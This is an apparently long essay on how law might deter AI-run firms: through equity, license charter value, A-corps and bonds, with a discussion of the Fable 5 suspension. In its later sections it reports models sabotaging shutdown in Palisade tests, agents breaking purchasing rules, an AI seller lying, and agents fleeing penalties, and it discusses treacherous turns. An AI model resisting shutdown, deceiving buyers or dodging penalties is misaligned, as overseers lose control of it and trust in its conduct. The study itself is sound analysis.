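Owners' equity works the same way if an AI system runs the firm. If the owners of an AI-run lender had invested $8 million, they would lose it before depositors or other creditors lost anything. They would therefore have reason to limit what the system may do, read its records and replace it if it made bad loans. Limited liability would still cap their losses at what they had invested, so an owner who had put in very little would have little reason to do any of this.

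An AI manager with no bonus would have no pay-related reason to prefer the property bet, but it might still choose the bet if the owners told it to maximize their expected profit. With $4 million of equity, the bet is worth $3 million to the owners, so a system that followed that instruction exactly would take it. A human banker might hesitate out of caution, conscience or fear for her career. Capital rules for an AI-run lender therefore shouldn't rely on the manager being more careful than the owners' incentives imply.

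Retained risk would fall on the owners as well. An AI-run lender that had to keep the first losses on loans it sold would lose money if they failed, which would give its owners a reason to tell it to vet borrowers properly. Ashcraft and colleagues' finding suggests that a regulator would also need to check whether the lender had passed the risk to an affiliate. A system able to trade through many companies at once could move the risk faster than human staff and in smaller pieces.

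An AI manager has no salary to claw back, but Chan and colleagues' results are still relevant to how owners instruct it. An agent told to meet a profit target without misstating the accounts might cut safety testing instead, and it may search for permitted shortcuts more thoroughly than a human executive would.

A rule could cover the money that owners take out. Suppose an AI-run lender pays its owners $5 million in dividends based on loans that later fail. A regulator could require the owners to return the money, just as executives can be required to return bonuses based on wrong figures. The owners may have spent it or moved it abroad by then, so it would be safer to make the lender hold back part of each dividend until the loans have had time to fail.

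## Charter value and revocable licenses

A license to operate can put a firm's expected future profits at risk, whereas a rule that holds back dividends puts at risk money the firm has already earned. If the law lets only a few firms into a business, each can charge more than it could in open competition, and a regulator with the power to cancel a firm's license can end the resulting profits. Economists call the present value of the profits that a license makes possible its charter value, or franchise value. The term "charter value" comes from banking, where a firm needs a charter to take deposits.

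In Klein and Leffler's model, a firm earns its premium only while customers trust it. A licensed firm earns its extra profit because the law keeps rivals out, so its customers don't need to be able to judge its work, but a regulator has to judge it for them.

### How a license becomes a stake

Suppose a license lets the purchasing firm earn $20 million a year more than its owners could earn elsewhere. If those profits start next year and continue forever, then at an interest rate of 10% they are worth

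$20 million / 0.10 = $200 million.

If cheating carries a one-in-four chance of losing a license worth $200 million, the threat of losing it deters any fraud worth up to $50 million, and the firm doesn't have to deposit anything.

The license has to be scarce, though. Delaware's draft bill would not limit the number of artificial intelligence companies, so registration alone would bring a company's owner little extra profit. The owner would lose little if the state revoked the registration, unless the state also barred the owner from registering again.

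The stake also depends on how much of the future the regulator can take away.

| What the regulator does | Present value of the lost profit |
|---|---|
| Cancels a permanent license | $200 million |
| Cancels a license with ten years left and no prospect of renewal | about $123 million |
| Cancels a license with one year left and no prospect of renewal | about $18 million |
| Suspends the license for 19 days | about $1 million |

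A license that is about to expire with no chance of renewal brings back the problem of the last transaction. Short licenses can still work if firms that behave well can count on renewal, because a firm that cheats then risks losing all later renewals.

### Who pays for charter value

The $20 million a year comes from customers, who pay more because fewer firms compete for their business. A $200 million cash deposit would put the same amount at stake. If the firm's capital costs 10% and the deposit earns 4%, the firm would pay a net $12 million a year. So charter value can cost customers more than a deposit would, but a firm can put charter value at stake without having $200 million.

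The government can recover some of the money by selling the license. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, suggest a license fee for another reason, to stop new firms from competing the profits away. A $200 million fee serves the same purpose as spending on brand names in Klein and Leffler's account, and a firm that has paid it still loses $200 million if it cheats. However, a government that can resell a canceled license has a reason to cancel it on a pretext, like anyone else who gets to keep a forfeited stake.

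Charter value can shrink quickly as the number of firms grows. Repullo (2002), in *Capital Requirements, Market Power and Risk-Taking in Banking*, imagines n banks spaced evenly around a circle, with savers who find it costly to travel to a distant bank. Each bank's charter is worth

μ/(ρn²),

where μ is the cost of travel and ρ is the return that owners require. Twice as many banks means half as many savers for each bank and half the profit on each saver's deposit, so each charter is worth a quarter as much. If five firms had charters worth $200 million each, ten firms would have charters worth $50 million each. With a one-in-four chance of punishment, the largest fraud that the license deters would fall from $50 million to $12.5 million.

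### Evidence from American banks

American banks failed much more often in the 1980s than in the decades before. Deposit insurance had long given banks a reason to gamble, since the insurer would bear much of the loss, so it could not by itself explain why failures rose so late. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed that competition had reduced the value of bank charters, which left owners with less to lose. Keeley tested this in the working-paper version (1988), using data on 85 large bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 1970 to 1986.

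Keeley measured charter value as the ratio of the market value of a bank's assets to their value in its accounts. Suppose a bank's accounts show $100 million in assets and $92 million in debts, but its shares are worth $12 million on the stock market. Investors are then valuing the assets at $104 million, and the extra $4 million is roughly the value of the charter.

This ratio fell as states let banks compete more freely. Banks with higher ratios held more capital and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, whose owners would lose money if the bank failed. Hellmann and colleagues read these results as linking the reforms to lower charter values and to the bank failures of the 1980s.

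Part of the result on capital is automatic, because Keeley measured capital at market value, and a high share price raises both capital and the ratio. The interest rates are better evidence, since they reflect what people with money at risk thought of each bank. But a well-managed bank would have both a high share price and a low risk of failure, even if its managers never thought about the charter.

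Later studies mostly support Keeley. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan found in 1996 that American banks with more charter value held more capital and spread their lending more widely. Gorton and Rosen argued in 1995 that managers whom shareholders couldn't easily remove explained the risk-taking of the 1980s better than deposit insurance did. If they are right, a valuable charter may do little to restrain a manager who doesn't own much of the bank.

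### When capital rules shrink the stake

Capital requirements give a bank's owners more to lose now, but they can also reduce the profits the owners expect later. Hellmann and colleagues show that the second effect can be larger, in which case a stricter capital rule makes a bank more likely to gamble.

Suppose a bank has $100 of deposits and owes its depositors $106 at the end of the year. Safe loans return $1.10 for each dollar lent. A gamble has an 80% chance of returning $1.20 per dollar, and otherwise returns so little that the bank fails and loses its charter. The owners discount future profits at 10% a year, but any capital the bank has to raise costs 20% a year.

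Without capital, safe loans earn $4 a year ($110 − $106). The gamble earns $14 four times in five, an average of $11.20, which is $7.20 more than the safe loans earn. The charter is worth $40 ($4/0.10), so a 20% chance of losing it costs the owners an average of $8. Because this is more than the $7.20 gain, they choose the safe loans. With more capital, the same calculation gives a different answer.

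| Capital | Yearly profit from safe loans | Average yearly profit from the gamble | Extra profit from gambling | Average loss of charter value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 | $11.20 | $7.20 | $8 | Safe loans |
| $10 | $3 | $8.80 | $5.80 | $6 | Safe loans |
| $20 | $2 | $6.40 | $4.40 | $4 | Gamble |

More capital makes the gamble less profitable, because the owners lose their own money when it fails. But each $10 of capital reduces the yearly profit on safe loans by $1, and therefore the charter's value by $10. With $20 of capital, the charter has lost half its value and no longer deters the gamble. This happens only if the owners care enough about future profits, because owners who care mainly about this year have little charter value to lose.

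Hellmann and colleagues' second argument against relying on capital rules alone doesn't assume that owners are patient. A bank that means to gamble expects to earn more on each deposit than a careful bank, so it can offer savers a slightly higher rate and take deposits from its rivals. A capital requirement has to be large enough to make this unprofitable as well. Hellmann and colleagues propose adding a ceiling on deposit rates, which stops the gambling bank from outbidding the others and protects every bank's future profits. The United States had such ceilings until the 1980s. Banks competed for savers with free toasters and extra branches, which used up some of the profit the ceilings were protecting. Savers can now move their money to money-market funds if banks pay them too little.

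Repullo replies that a capital requirement applies to every bank, so banks can pass its cost on to depositors. In the example, a $20 requirement costs each bank $2 a year. If they all pay depositors $104 instead of $106, the profit on safe loans returns to $4 and the charter to $40. The gamble then brings in only $4 more than safe loans, while the average loss of charter value is $8, so the bank chooses the safe loans. In Repullo's model, a high enough capital requirement always makes careful banking possible, but savers pay for it and may even receive negative interest. Repullo prefers requiring more capital only for risky assets, which can deter gambling without this cost.

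Much of the disagreement is about whether savers can go elsewhere. In Repullo's model, savers can only put their money in a bank, so they bear the whole cost of the capital rule. If they could move to a money-market fund, the banks would bear some of it, and charter value would fall as Hellmann and colleagues expect. Repullo also objects to assuming that new capital costs more than the owners' discount rate, because the owners could then save money by reinvesting their profits. If the owners in the example discounted the future at 20% as well, the bank would gamble in every row of the table, but more capital would make gambling less attractive.

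The same problem can arise when a regulator requires a licensed firm to post a deposit. Suppose the firm with the $200 million license has to deposit $40 million. The deposit earns 4% but the firm's capital costs 10%, so the firm loses $2.4 million a year. If it can't raise its prices, its charter value falls by $24 million, so the deposit adds only $16 million to its total stake.

### Will the regulator revoke the license?

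Hellmann and colleagues assume that a regulator closes every insolvent bank at the end of the year, but during the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators left many insolvent lenders open. An owner whose bank is insolvent has nothing to lose and may gamble on a recovery. Hellmann and colleagues put the losses from the crisis at $180 billion, or 3.2% of a year's national output.

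Between 1980 and 1994, regulators closed or rescued more than 1,600 federally insured banks, but they treated the largest banks differently. When Continental Illinois, one of the country's largest banks, was about to fail in 1984, the government kept it open and protected all its depositors. That September, the federal official who supervised national banks told Congress that regulators would not let any of the eleven largest fail.

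The government can keep a bank open without protecting its owners. Continental's shareholders lost almost everything, and the government replaced its senior managers. When regulators close a smaller bank, they usually sell its deposits to another bank, whose branches serve the same customers within days. A threat to revoke a license is more credible when another organization can take over the work. But most of these smaller banks lost their charters because they were insolvent, which is usually easier to establish than misconduct.

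Uber's history in London shows how hard it can be to take away a popular firm's license for misconduct. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, refused to renew Uber's license in September 2017, when about 3.5 million people in the city used the app and 40,000 drivers worked through it. Uber appealed and kept operating, and in June 2018 a court gave it a 15-month license. The authority refused again in November 2019, partly because unauthorized drivers had used other drivers' accounts for at least 14,000 trips. Uber appealed again, kept operating, and won an 18-month license in September 2020.

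The threat still had some effect, since Uber changed its management and its driver checks to win the appeals. But its owners had reason to expect a short, conditional license rather than the loss of the London market. A regulator's reluctance to revoke a license lowers q in the basic condition. If a regulator proves half of all serious violations but revokes the license in only one proven case in ten, q is 0.05, and a $200 million charter deters only frauds worth up to $10 million. As a licensed firm grows, its charter becomes more valuable, but the regulator may also become less willing to revoke it. A penalty that spares existing customers, such as a ban on taking new ones, may be more credible.

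### Powers to stop AI models

As of late 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has a general licensing system for advanced AI models. Officials have other ways to take a model off the market, and Anthropic has proposed another.

| Power | Who can use it | On what finding | For how long | What kind of power it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | That the step is necessary and appropriate | No fixed limit | A product recall |
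| Export controls on Claude Fable 5 | The US Commerce Department | A national-security concern, with no published standard | 18 days in this case | An emergency stop in the form of a license requirement |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | A near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | Not specified in published summaries | An emergency stop |

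#### The European Union

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task. It can ask a developer to withdraw a model, recall it or restrict its availability, and fine a developer that refuses. It may first open talks with the developer, and it can make any safety commitments the developer offers binding. A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so there is no license to revoke. The Act doesn't limit the number of developers either, so it creates no charter value. A developer that had to withdraw a model would lose its European sales of that model, possibly a large sum, but could keep selling others.

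#### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a license before giving any foreign national access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access resumed the next day.

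Nearly a week after the order, the government had given no official explanation, according to Duncan (2026) in The Washington Post. Rozenshtein (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had bypassed the model's safeguards and made it usable as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the bypass was narrow and had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could find. Amazon and five other companies found the bypass while testing the model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

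The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein thought export law offered at least a plausible one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. One regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, but the order covered nearly all foreigners. A user who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model itself, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on the first one's answers. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the order.

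The order formally imposed a license requirement, but Anthropic had no license to lose because it hadn't needed one until then. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Commerce dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Some observers still saw the start of a licensing system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes that developers now needed the government's permission to release an advanced model. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers after a government request, and calls the arrangement ad hoc.

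An unpredictable power to suspend models is a poor deterrent even when a suspension is expensive. A developer can avoid misconduct only if it knows what counts as misconduct. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. If a careful developer is as likely to lose access to its market as a careless one, the threat gives neither a reason to take more care. Developers may instead work on staying on good terms with officials.

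A suspension also hurts people who did nothing wrong. Market Realist's *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?* (2026) reports that Anthropic objected to recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people used. A shop managed by Fable 5 would have had to find another model that night or close for 19 days. Harm to these customers gives officials a reason to end a suspension quickly, whether or not the developer has fixed the problem. Officials could sustain a longer suspension more easily if customers were able to switch to another model.

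#### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has since shared a draft bill with members of Congress that would set a much narrower test. According to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent danger. The danger would have to be large enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

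The bill would also require outside evaluators to review the developers it covers and report any imminent risk of these kinds to Commerce within 72 hours. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't affect the evaluator's independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. That condition may be hard to enforce if the developer also chooses the evaluator, as it is when a company picks its own auditor.

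The judge and the written test would make an arbitrary halt less likely than it was in June. They would also make any halt rarer and slower. Anthropic would be subject to the law, so it has an interest in a high threshold. Rozenshtein notes that days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favoritism. The bill is still an early draft and competes with several others in Congress.

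Even if the proposal passed, the power to halt a model would give developers only a weak stake in good conduct, because a halt would depend on how dangerous the model is, not on how the developer behaved. A developer that followed every rule could lose its main product when somebody discovered a new danger, while one that falsified a safety report about a fairly harmless model would not face a halt. A revocable license could penalize that falsification if honest reporting were a condition of keeping the license.

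## What an AI-run organization could be made to forfeit

Losing a license would hurt an AI-run organization only if the license was worth keeping. The organization will usually have other things that a court, supplier or regulator could take away, though it could easily copy or move some of them first.

| What it has | Can anyone take it? | Can the organization copy or move it first? | Who feels the loss? |
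|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Yes, most easily if a third party already holds it | It can send its own cash abroad in seconds, but not money in escrow | The owner, and the AI manager if its task needs the money |
| Computing contracts | Yes, the provider can cut off service | It can't copy them, but it can rent elsewhere | The AI manager, until it finds a replacement, and the owner |
| Data | A court can order deletion | Yes, very easily | The owner, if no copy survives |
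| Licenses | Yes, the issuing authority can cancel them | No, but the owner may apply again under another name | The owner, who loses future profits |
| Accounts and signing keys | Yes, the bank or registry can cancel them | Copies stop working after cancellation | The AI manager, which can no longer act, and the owner |
| Track record | No, but publicity can ruin it | It can abandon a bad record and start again | The owner, who loses customers |
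| Model weights | Rarely, because most organizations rent their models | Yes, very easily | Often nobody |
| Right to keep operating | Yes, the state can dissolve the company | No, but the owner may register another | The owner, and the AI manager if nobody restarts it |

Seizing information does little to an organization that has kept a copy. Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. An AI-run shop that rents its model from a developer has no weights to forfeit. If it runs a model that anyone can download, a court could delete its copy, but the shop could download another the same day. Arbel and colleagues compare weights in a folder to DNA in a test tube, because weights do nothing until someone supplies computers to run them. Cutting off the shop's access to computers would therefore hurt it more than deleting its weights.

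Permissions are harder for an agent to take with it, because they depend on someone else's records. A signing key is a secret number that lets software prove that a message came from a particular organization. An agent can copy the key, but every copy becomes useless once the registry that vouches for the key cancels it. The registry has to act quickly, because until it does, anyone holding the key can use it to transfer the organization's cash.

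A computing contract is a smaller stake than its price suggests. Suppose a firm pays $2 million a year for computing that would now cost $3 million a year, and the contract has five years left. Losing the contract would cost the firm $1 million a year, or about $4.3 million in present value at 5%. A firm that rents by the hour at the market price would lose only the business it misses while finding another provider.

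The value of a track record also depends on the cost of replacing it, since an owner with a ruined name could buy a company with a good one. The losses from forfeiting a license and a good name overlap. If a firm needs both to earn profits worth $20 million, it has $20 million at stake, not $40 million, because losing either one would eliminate those profits.

### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose putting what an AI-run organization could lose in one legal entity, the A-corp. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. Its human owners would have to identify themselves, and any sale of the A-corp would take effect only once the sale was publicly recorded. The owners' liability would be limited in much the same way as under Delaware's draft.

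The owner would give a master signing key to an AI manager. The manager could issue limited permissions, for example letting one agent compare suppliers without spending anything and another spend up to $100. A supplier's software would check each agent's permission against a public registry before accepting an order. The law would treat every signed action as the A-corp's own, so the A-corp couldn't escape a contract by arguing that one of its agents had misbehaved. This would give the manager a reason to hand out permissions carefully. The signatures would also let investigators trace an order back to the A-corp and its owner.

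These arrangements mainly help the law reach the owner. Arbel and colleagues also want confiscation to deter the AI manager when the owner can't foresee or supervise what it does. They argue that an AI system needs money and computing power whether its goal is discovering drugs or stocking a vending machine. Losing them sets the system back, so a competent system will avoid conduct that leads to confiscation.

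This argument has four premises:

1. The AI systems that run the A-corp have reasonably stable goals.
2. They take possible losses into account when they decide what to do.
3. The A-corp's assets matter to those goals.
4. The A-corp that loses its assets is the one whose systems broke the rule.

### Whether the goals are stable

Arbel and colleagues describe a model's goals as a mixture of what it generalized from training, the developer's instructions, the user's request and the situation, which often conflict. They expect stability to come from the way an A-corp organizes itself. If a manager shares the master key with a system that has other goals, the money will go to those goals, so the manager has reason to share power only with systems it trusts. A-corps that share power with the wrong systems will run out of money to pay for computing. Those that survive should behave as if they had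 a single set of goals.

This process may work, but if an A-corp cheats a client out of $12 million and then collapses, the client has still lost the money. The surviving A-corps may also be dishonest. Suppose fraud brings in $10 million and carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $40 million. The average loss is only $400,000, so competition will favor A-corps that cheat. Selection favors good conduct only when the stake already satisfies the basic condition, S ≥ g/q.

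### How agents respond to possible losses

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested the second premise by varying both a fine and the odds of an audit. Twelve language models, ten of them with freely available weights, each acted as a purchasing assistant in a simulated office chat, with instructions to keep costs down. For purchases over $1,000, a state regulation favored suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for an order of toner cartridges and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800, so breaking the rule saved the company $2,400.

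| Fine | How the instructions described an audit | Chance of punishment at which the average fine equals the saving |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | Unlikely | 100% |
| $4,800 | Possible | 50% |
| $7,200 | Likely | 33% |

An assistant that only minimized average cost would ignore the small fine and obey the rule under the large one. Okamoto and colleagues also varied the wording of the regulation, presenting it as a command, as a plain statement that it existed, or with a note that it wasn't mandatory but uncertified suppliers might cost extra. The table shows how often five of the models chose a certified supplier.

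| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Plain statement, no fine | Plain statement, small fine | "Not mandatory," large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% | 71% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% | 79% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% | 18% |

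When the regulation was a plain statement, adding the small fine made six of the twelve models less likely to obey. They seem to have treated the fine as the price of breaking the rule. Gneezy and Rustichini found the same effect in 2000 at daycare centers, where parents picked up their children late more often once there was a fine for it. So a stake that is too small can be worse than none, at least for an agent that would otherwise have obeyed.

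The last column fits the theory less well. A likely $7,200 fine should outweigh a $2,400 saving, yet only four of the twelve models complied every time, and Gemini usually didn't. When the regulation was worded as a command, the large fine brought Gemini back to 100% compliance. Gemini may have treated the fine as unlikely to apply to a rule that wasn't mandatory, but if so, its conduct depended on the wording as well as on the size of the loss.

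Grok's compliance under the small fine rose from 8% to 92% when the instructions mentioned that another company had been fined. But when the regulation was presented as a plain statement with a small fine, an employee pleading an urgent deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less. Adding an instruction to follow the law whatever the user asked fully restored compliance in only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash. A manager whose priorities change this easily also gives the first premise little support.

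Each combination ran only 25 times, so a single percentage could be off by about ten points in either direction. The experiment also covered only one kind of purchase. Because the company would have paid the fine, not the assistant, the experiment shows how models weigh a loss to the organization they work for, the kind an A-corp would suffer, but not how they would weigh losing their own access to computing.

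#### Punishment among agents

Punishment did not increase cooperation among the AI agents simulated in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026). Four players each received 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and chose how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player, so each token contributed cost its contributor 0.6 tokens but made the group better off. When people could punish each other, their contributions in the final round rose by about twelve tokens. Among the AI agents, contributions fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model. This may be partly because some agents punished the most generous players from the start. Punishing those who behave well weakens their reason to do so, as when an honest firm loses a bond by mistake.

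Some agents avoid enforcement if they can. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which agents could join a group that punished free riders or one that didn't. Agents built on GPT-4o joined the group with punishments and cooperated, while agents built on models trained for step-by-step reasoning joined the other group and exploited it. This suggests that more capable planners take penalties into account, but may respond by moving somewhere without them.

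#### Reputation as a penalty

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studies AI sellers in an online marketplace that lowers a seller's reputation when buyers complain. Because some complaints are false, one rule it tests forgives a low rate of complaints. A model told to lie just enough to stay within that allowance lied far more than it allowed, and its reputation collapsed. The penalty limited the harm to buyers but didn't make the seller honest.

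A seller that calculated perfectly could lie a little and never lose anything. The amount it could hide is proportional to

p_false/(p_det − p_false),

where p_det is the chance that a lie leads to a complaint and p_false is the chance that honest conduct does. The denominator is the same q − f that determines how large a bond must be when honest firms sometimes lose it. On the paper's scale, the calculated harm from such a seller rises from 0.023 to 0.088 when the chance of detecting a lie falls to 30%. It reaches 0.125 when false complaints become four times as common as in the basic setting.

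#### Businesses run by models

The vending businesses that Andon Labs has run are less direct evidence, because they show how agents pursue profit but not how their conduct changes as a penalty grows. Arbel and colleagues cite running Anthropic's office vending machine, in a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, as an example of a goal that requires resources. They expect AI managers to look after those resources carefully, but the agent in that experiment was careless with them and gave steep discounts. An agent as intent on profit as Claude Opus 5 would probably be more careful, but it would also be more dangerous whenever the fine was small or unlikely.

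Arbel and colleagues offer skeptics an online simulation in which models face changing legal penalties, but report no results from it. The published experiments support a weaker version of their second premise. Many models take penalties into account, but inconsistently, and they differ widely. Across all the wordings and fines that Okamoto and colleagues tested, the least compliant model obeyed 43.5% of the time and the most compliant 89.5%. Neither standard benchmarks nor developers' descriptions of how they trained the models predicted which ones would obey.

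### Whether the assets matter to the AI manager

Almost any goal requires resources, but the goal may be finished before a punishment takes them away. Suppose the purchasing firm's AI manager has one goal, to equip the client's laboratories by Friday at the lowest cost. Forfeiting $40 million two years later would not interfere with that goal. It would be a serious setback if the goal were to equip as many laboratories as possible over the next ten years. The resource argument therefore works best for agents with long-lasting goals. For an agent with a short task, every job is the last transaction, so a stake has to take effect before the job ends. A deposit for each task might do this.

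The A-corp's assets also belong to its owner, who can take the profits as dividends or close it down, and the AI manager can't object. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner may not want to let a manager spend the money on its own goals. They suggest that the owner of a profitable A-corp might still pay its AI systems a kind of salary by letting them use some of its assets as they choose. Without such an arrangement, confiscation would matter to the manager only insofar as the manager shared the owner's aims or expected to keep using the money.

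Shutdown may be a loss that some models already act to avoid. Arbel and colleagues recount 2025 tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged an attempt to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy, which fits the idea that continued operation is valuable to some agents and that losing it matters less if a copy survives. But these models responded by interfering with the shutdown, so a regulator that threatened an AI manager with permanent shutdown would have to be sure that the manager couldn't disable the procedure.

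### Whether the right organization pays

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the fourth premise with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna is always blamed for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment won't deter Betty. If both twins are satisfied whenever either gets what she wants, punishing one won't deter them, and the law has to punish both. Anna might even confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her own money.

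Signatures solve part of this problem by identifying which A-corp ordered the reconditioned instruments, because the supplier won't ship without a valid signature. But an agent that breaks into a neighbor's network doesn't need to sign anything. Partly for this reason, Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI agents that deal with the public to act through registered A-corps, although an agent willing to commit a crime might also ignore that rule.

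An AI manager could also create the second pair of twins deliberately, by running many A-corps with the same goal and cheating through the one with the least to lose. Arbel and colleagues reply in a footnote that registering and funding each new A-corp costs money and that splitting up gets in the way of business. They point out that AT&T hasn't divided itself into millions of subsidiaries. This is a good reason not to expect a separate A-corp for every agent, but a dishonest manager may need only two, and they note elsewhere that people already hide behind subsidiaries of subsidiaries. If a second A-corp costs $1,000 to register and protects $30 million from confiscation, the fee won't discourage anyone, but requiring each A-corp to post its own $40 million would.

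### An A-corp that waits

An AI system might behave well for years and turn on people only once it was powerful enough to succeed, which writers on AI safety call a treacherous turn. A-corps could make this danger worse by giving such a system a legal way to grow rich.

Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to reduce the problem, though they don't claim to solve it. A system that wants resources would seek them anyway, but courts can see and confiscate the wealth an A-corp holds. A system that can earn money steadily and lawfully also has less to gain from going rogue. Other A-corps that profit from an orderly economy would have reason to stop one that threatened it. And because every A-corp has to guard against disloyal agents of its own, A-corps may develop tools that people can use to monitor A-corps.

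The second of these replies depends on the system's chance of success. As with a firm that tries to put itself beyond the reach of the law, the risk of losing $40 million outweighs a prize of up to $40 million at even odds, but only up to about $400,000 when success is 99% likely. Lawful wealth can therefore restrain a system that would probably fail, but hardly one that is almost sure to win. Opposition from other A-corps would help by making success less likely, unless they run on the same model and share its aims.

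### Organizations with no human owner

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, is much more pessimistic about companies run by software. He considers those that no human controls "impossible to punish" because they have no bodies to imprison, need not fear death, and can copy or sacrifice themselves without hesitation. He expects them to do best in crime, where these qualities give them the greatest advantage over companies that people control.

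Such a company may already be legally possible. LoPucki describes a method devised by law professor Shawn Bayern. A person sets up two limited liability companies, each with rules that put a computer program in charge. She makes each company a member of the other and then withdraws from both. Each still has one member, as the law expects, but neither has a human member. Because Delaware's draft lets one entity own another, an official would have to check that the chain of owners ends with a person.

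LoPucki also doubts that governments could enforce a ban. A company can register in one place, do business almost anywhere and move its registration if the rules become stricter. States compete to sell registrations, and when he wrote, most American states didn't ask who owned the companies they created. Congress has since provided for a federal register of owners, but Arbel and colleagues note that companies formed in the United States are currently exempt from reporting to it. They answer LoPucki that a government could control access to its markets and to computing power, which even a company registered abroad would need.

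The two views conflict less than they appear to, because they apply to organizations with different goals. LoPucki imagines founders who launch these companies to pay for terrorism, to harass opponents or to carry on a charity after the founder's death. The charity needs money every year, so confiscation would set it back even with no human owner. A program saving up for a single attack needs its money only until the attack. Afterward it has nothing to lose, and a bigger deposit wouldn't change that. Human owners don't fully solve this problem, but the law can try to deter them as well.

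### Deterring only the people

Some scholars would direct every penalty at people. According to Arbel and colleagues, the legal scholar Jack Balkin thinks the key question is how the law allocates rights and duties "among human beings" when AI systems cause harm. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue that responsibility should stay with humans and the firms that deploy AI agents, and that existing technical and commercial systems already do much to constrain those agents.

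This approach doesn't depend on any of the four premises. Suppose a company's AI agents make 1,000 purchases like the toner order each year. Breaking the rule saves $2,400 each time, and one violation in ten leads to a $30,000 fine, so each violation costs the owner an average of $600 more than it saves. A model that obeys 43.5% of the time would break the rule 565 times a year, and one that obeys 89.5% of the time would break it 105 times. The owner therefore saves about $276,000 a year by choosing the second model, even if neither model responds to fines. Okamoto and colleagues' models would behave differently in other work, but an owner with something to lose has a reason to test them first. A developer that had to pay part of the fine would have a reason to train models that obey.

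Arbel and colleagues reply that punishing only the owner is like punishing only Walmart when one of its employees commits murder. Even a careful employer may be unable to foresee the crime, while the employee could have chosen not to commit it. The comparison is fair, but it assumes that the AI agent responds to punishment as reliably as most employees do, which the experiments don't yet show. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, is more doubtful about the usual remedies, and warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might all fail with agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale nobody has had to supervise before.

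Owners may also be hard to hold responsible. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a founder who uses AI agents instead of hiring staff. One agent collects market data from websites, another studies patents to design a prototype, and a third writes financial forecasts for investors. The founder gives the first instructions and then leaves the agents alone. If the forecasts are fraudulent, a court may struggle to hold the founder liable for statements that no person wrote or approved. The investors would be more likely to recover something if the company had posted its own stake before asking for their money.

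## Bonds and escrow built for AI agents

When a company posts a stake in advance, somebody still has to decide when it should lose the money. On the Ethereum blockchain, software automatically takes money from a validator's deposit if the validator provably breaks certain rules, a penalty called slashing. Several groups have proposed similar deposits for AI agents, whose broken promises are usually harder to prove.

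### Why slashing works for validators

A validator deposits at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, for the right to propose and approve blocks of new transactions. It may not sign two different blocks for the same place in the record, or cast two contradictory votes. Only someone with the validator's secret key can produce its signature, so two conflicting signed messages prove the violation by themselves. Anyone can submit them to the network, which checks the signatures, takes part of the deposit and expels the validator.

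The detection probability (q) is therefore close to one, and honest validators rarely lose money unless they make a mistake such as running the same key on two machines. A deposit slightly larger than the gain from cheating is then enough to deter it. The penalty also grows when many validators break the rules at about the same time, because a serious attack needs many of them.

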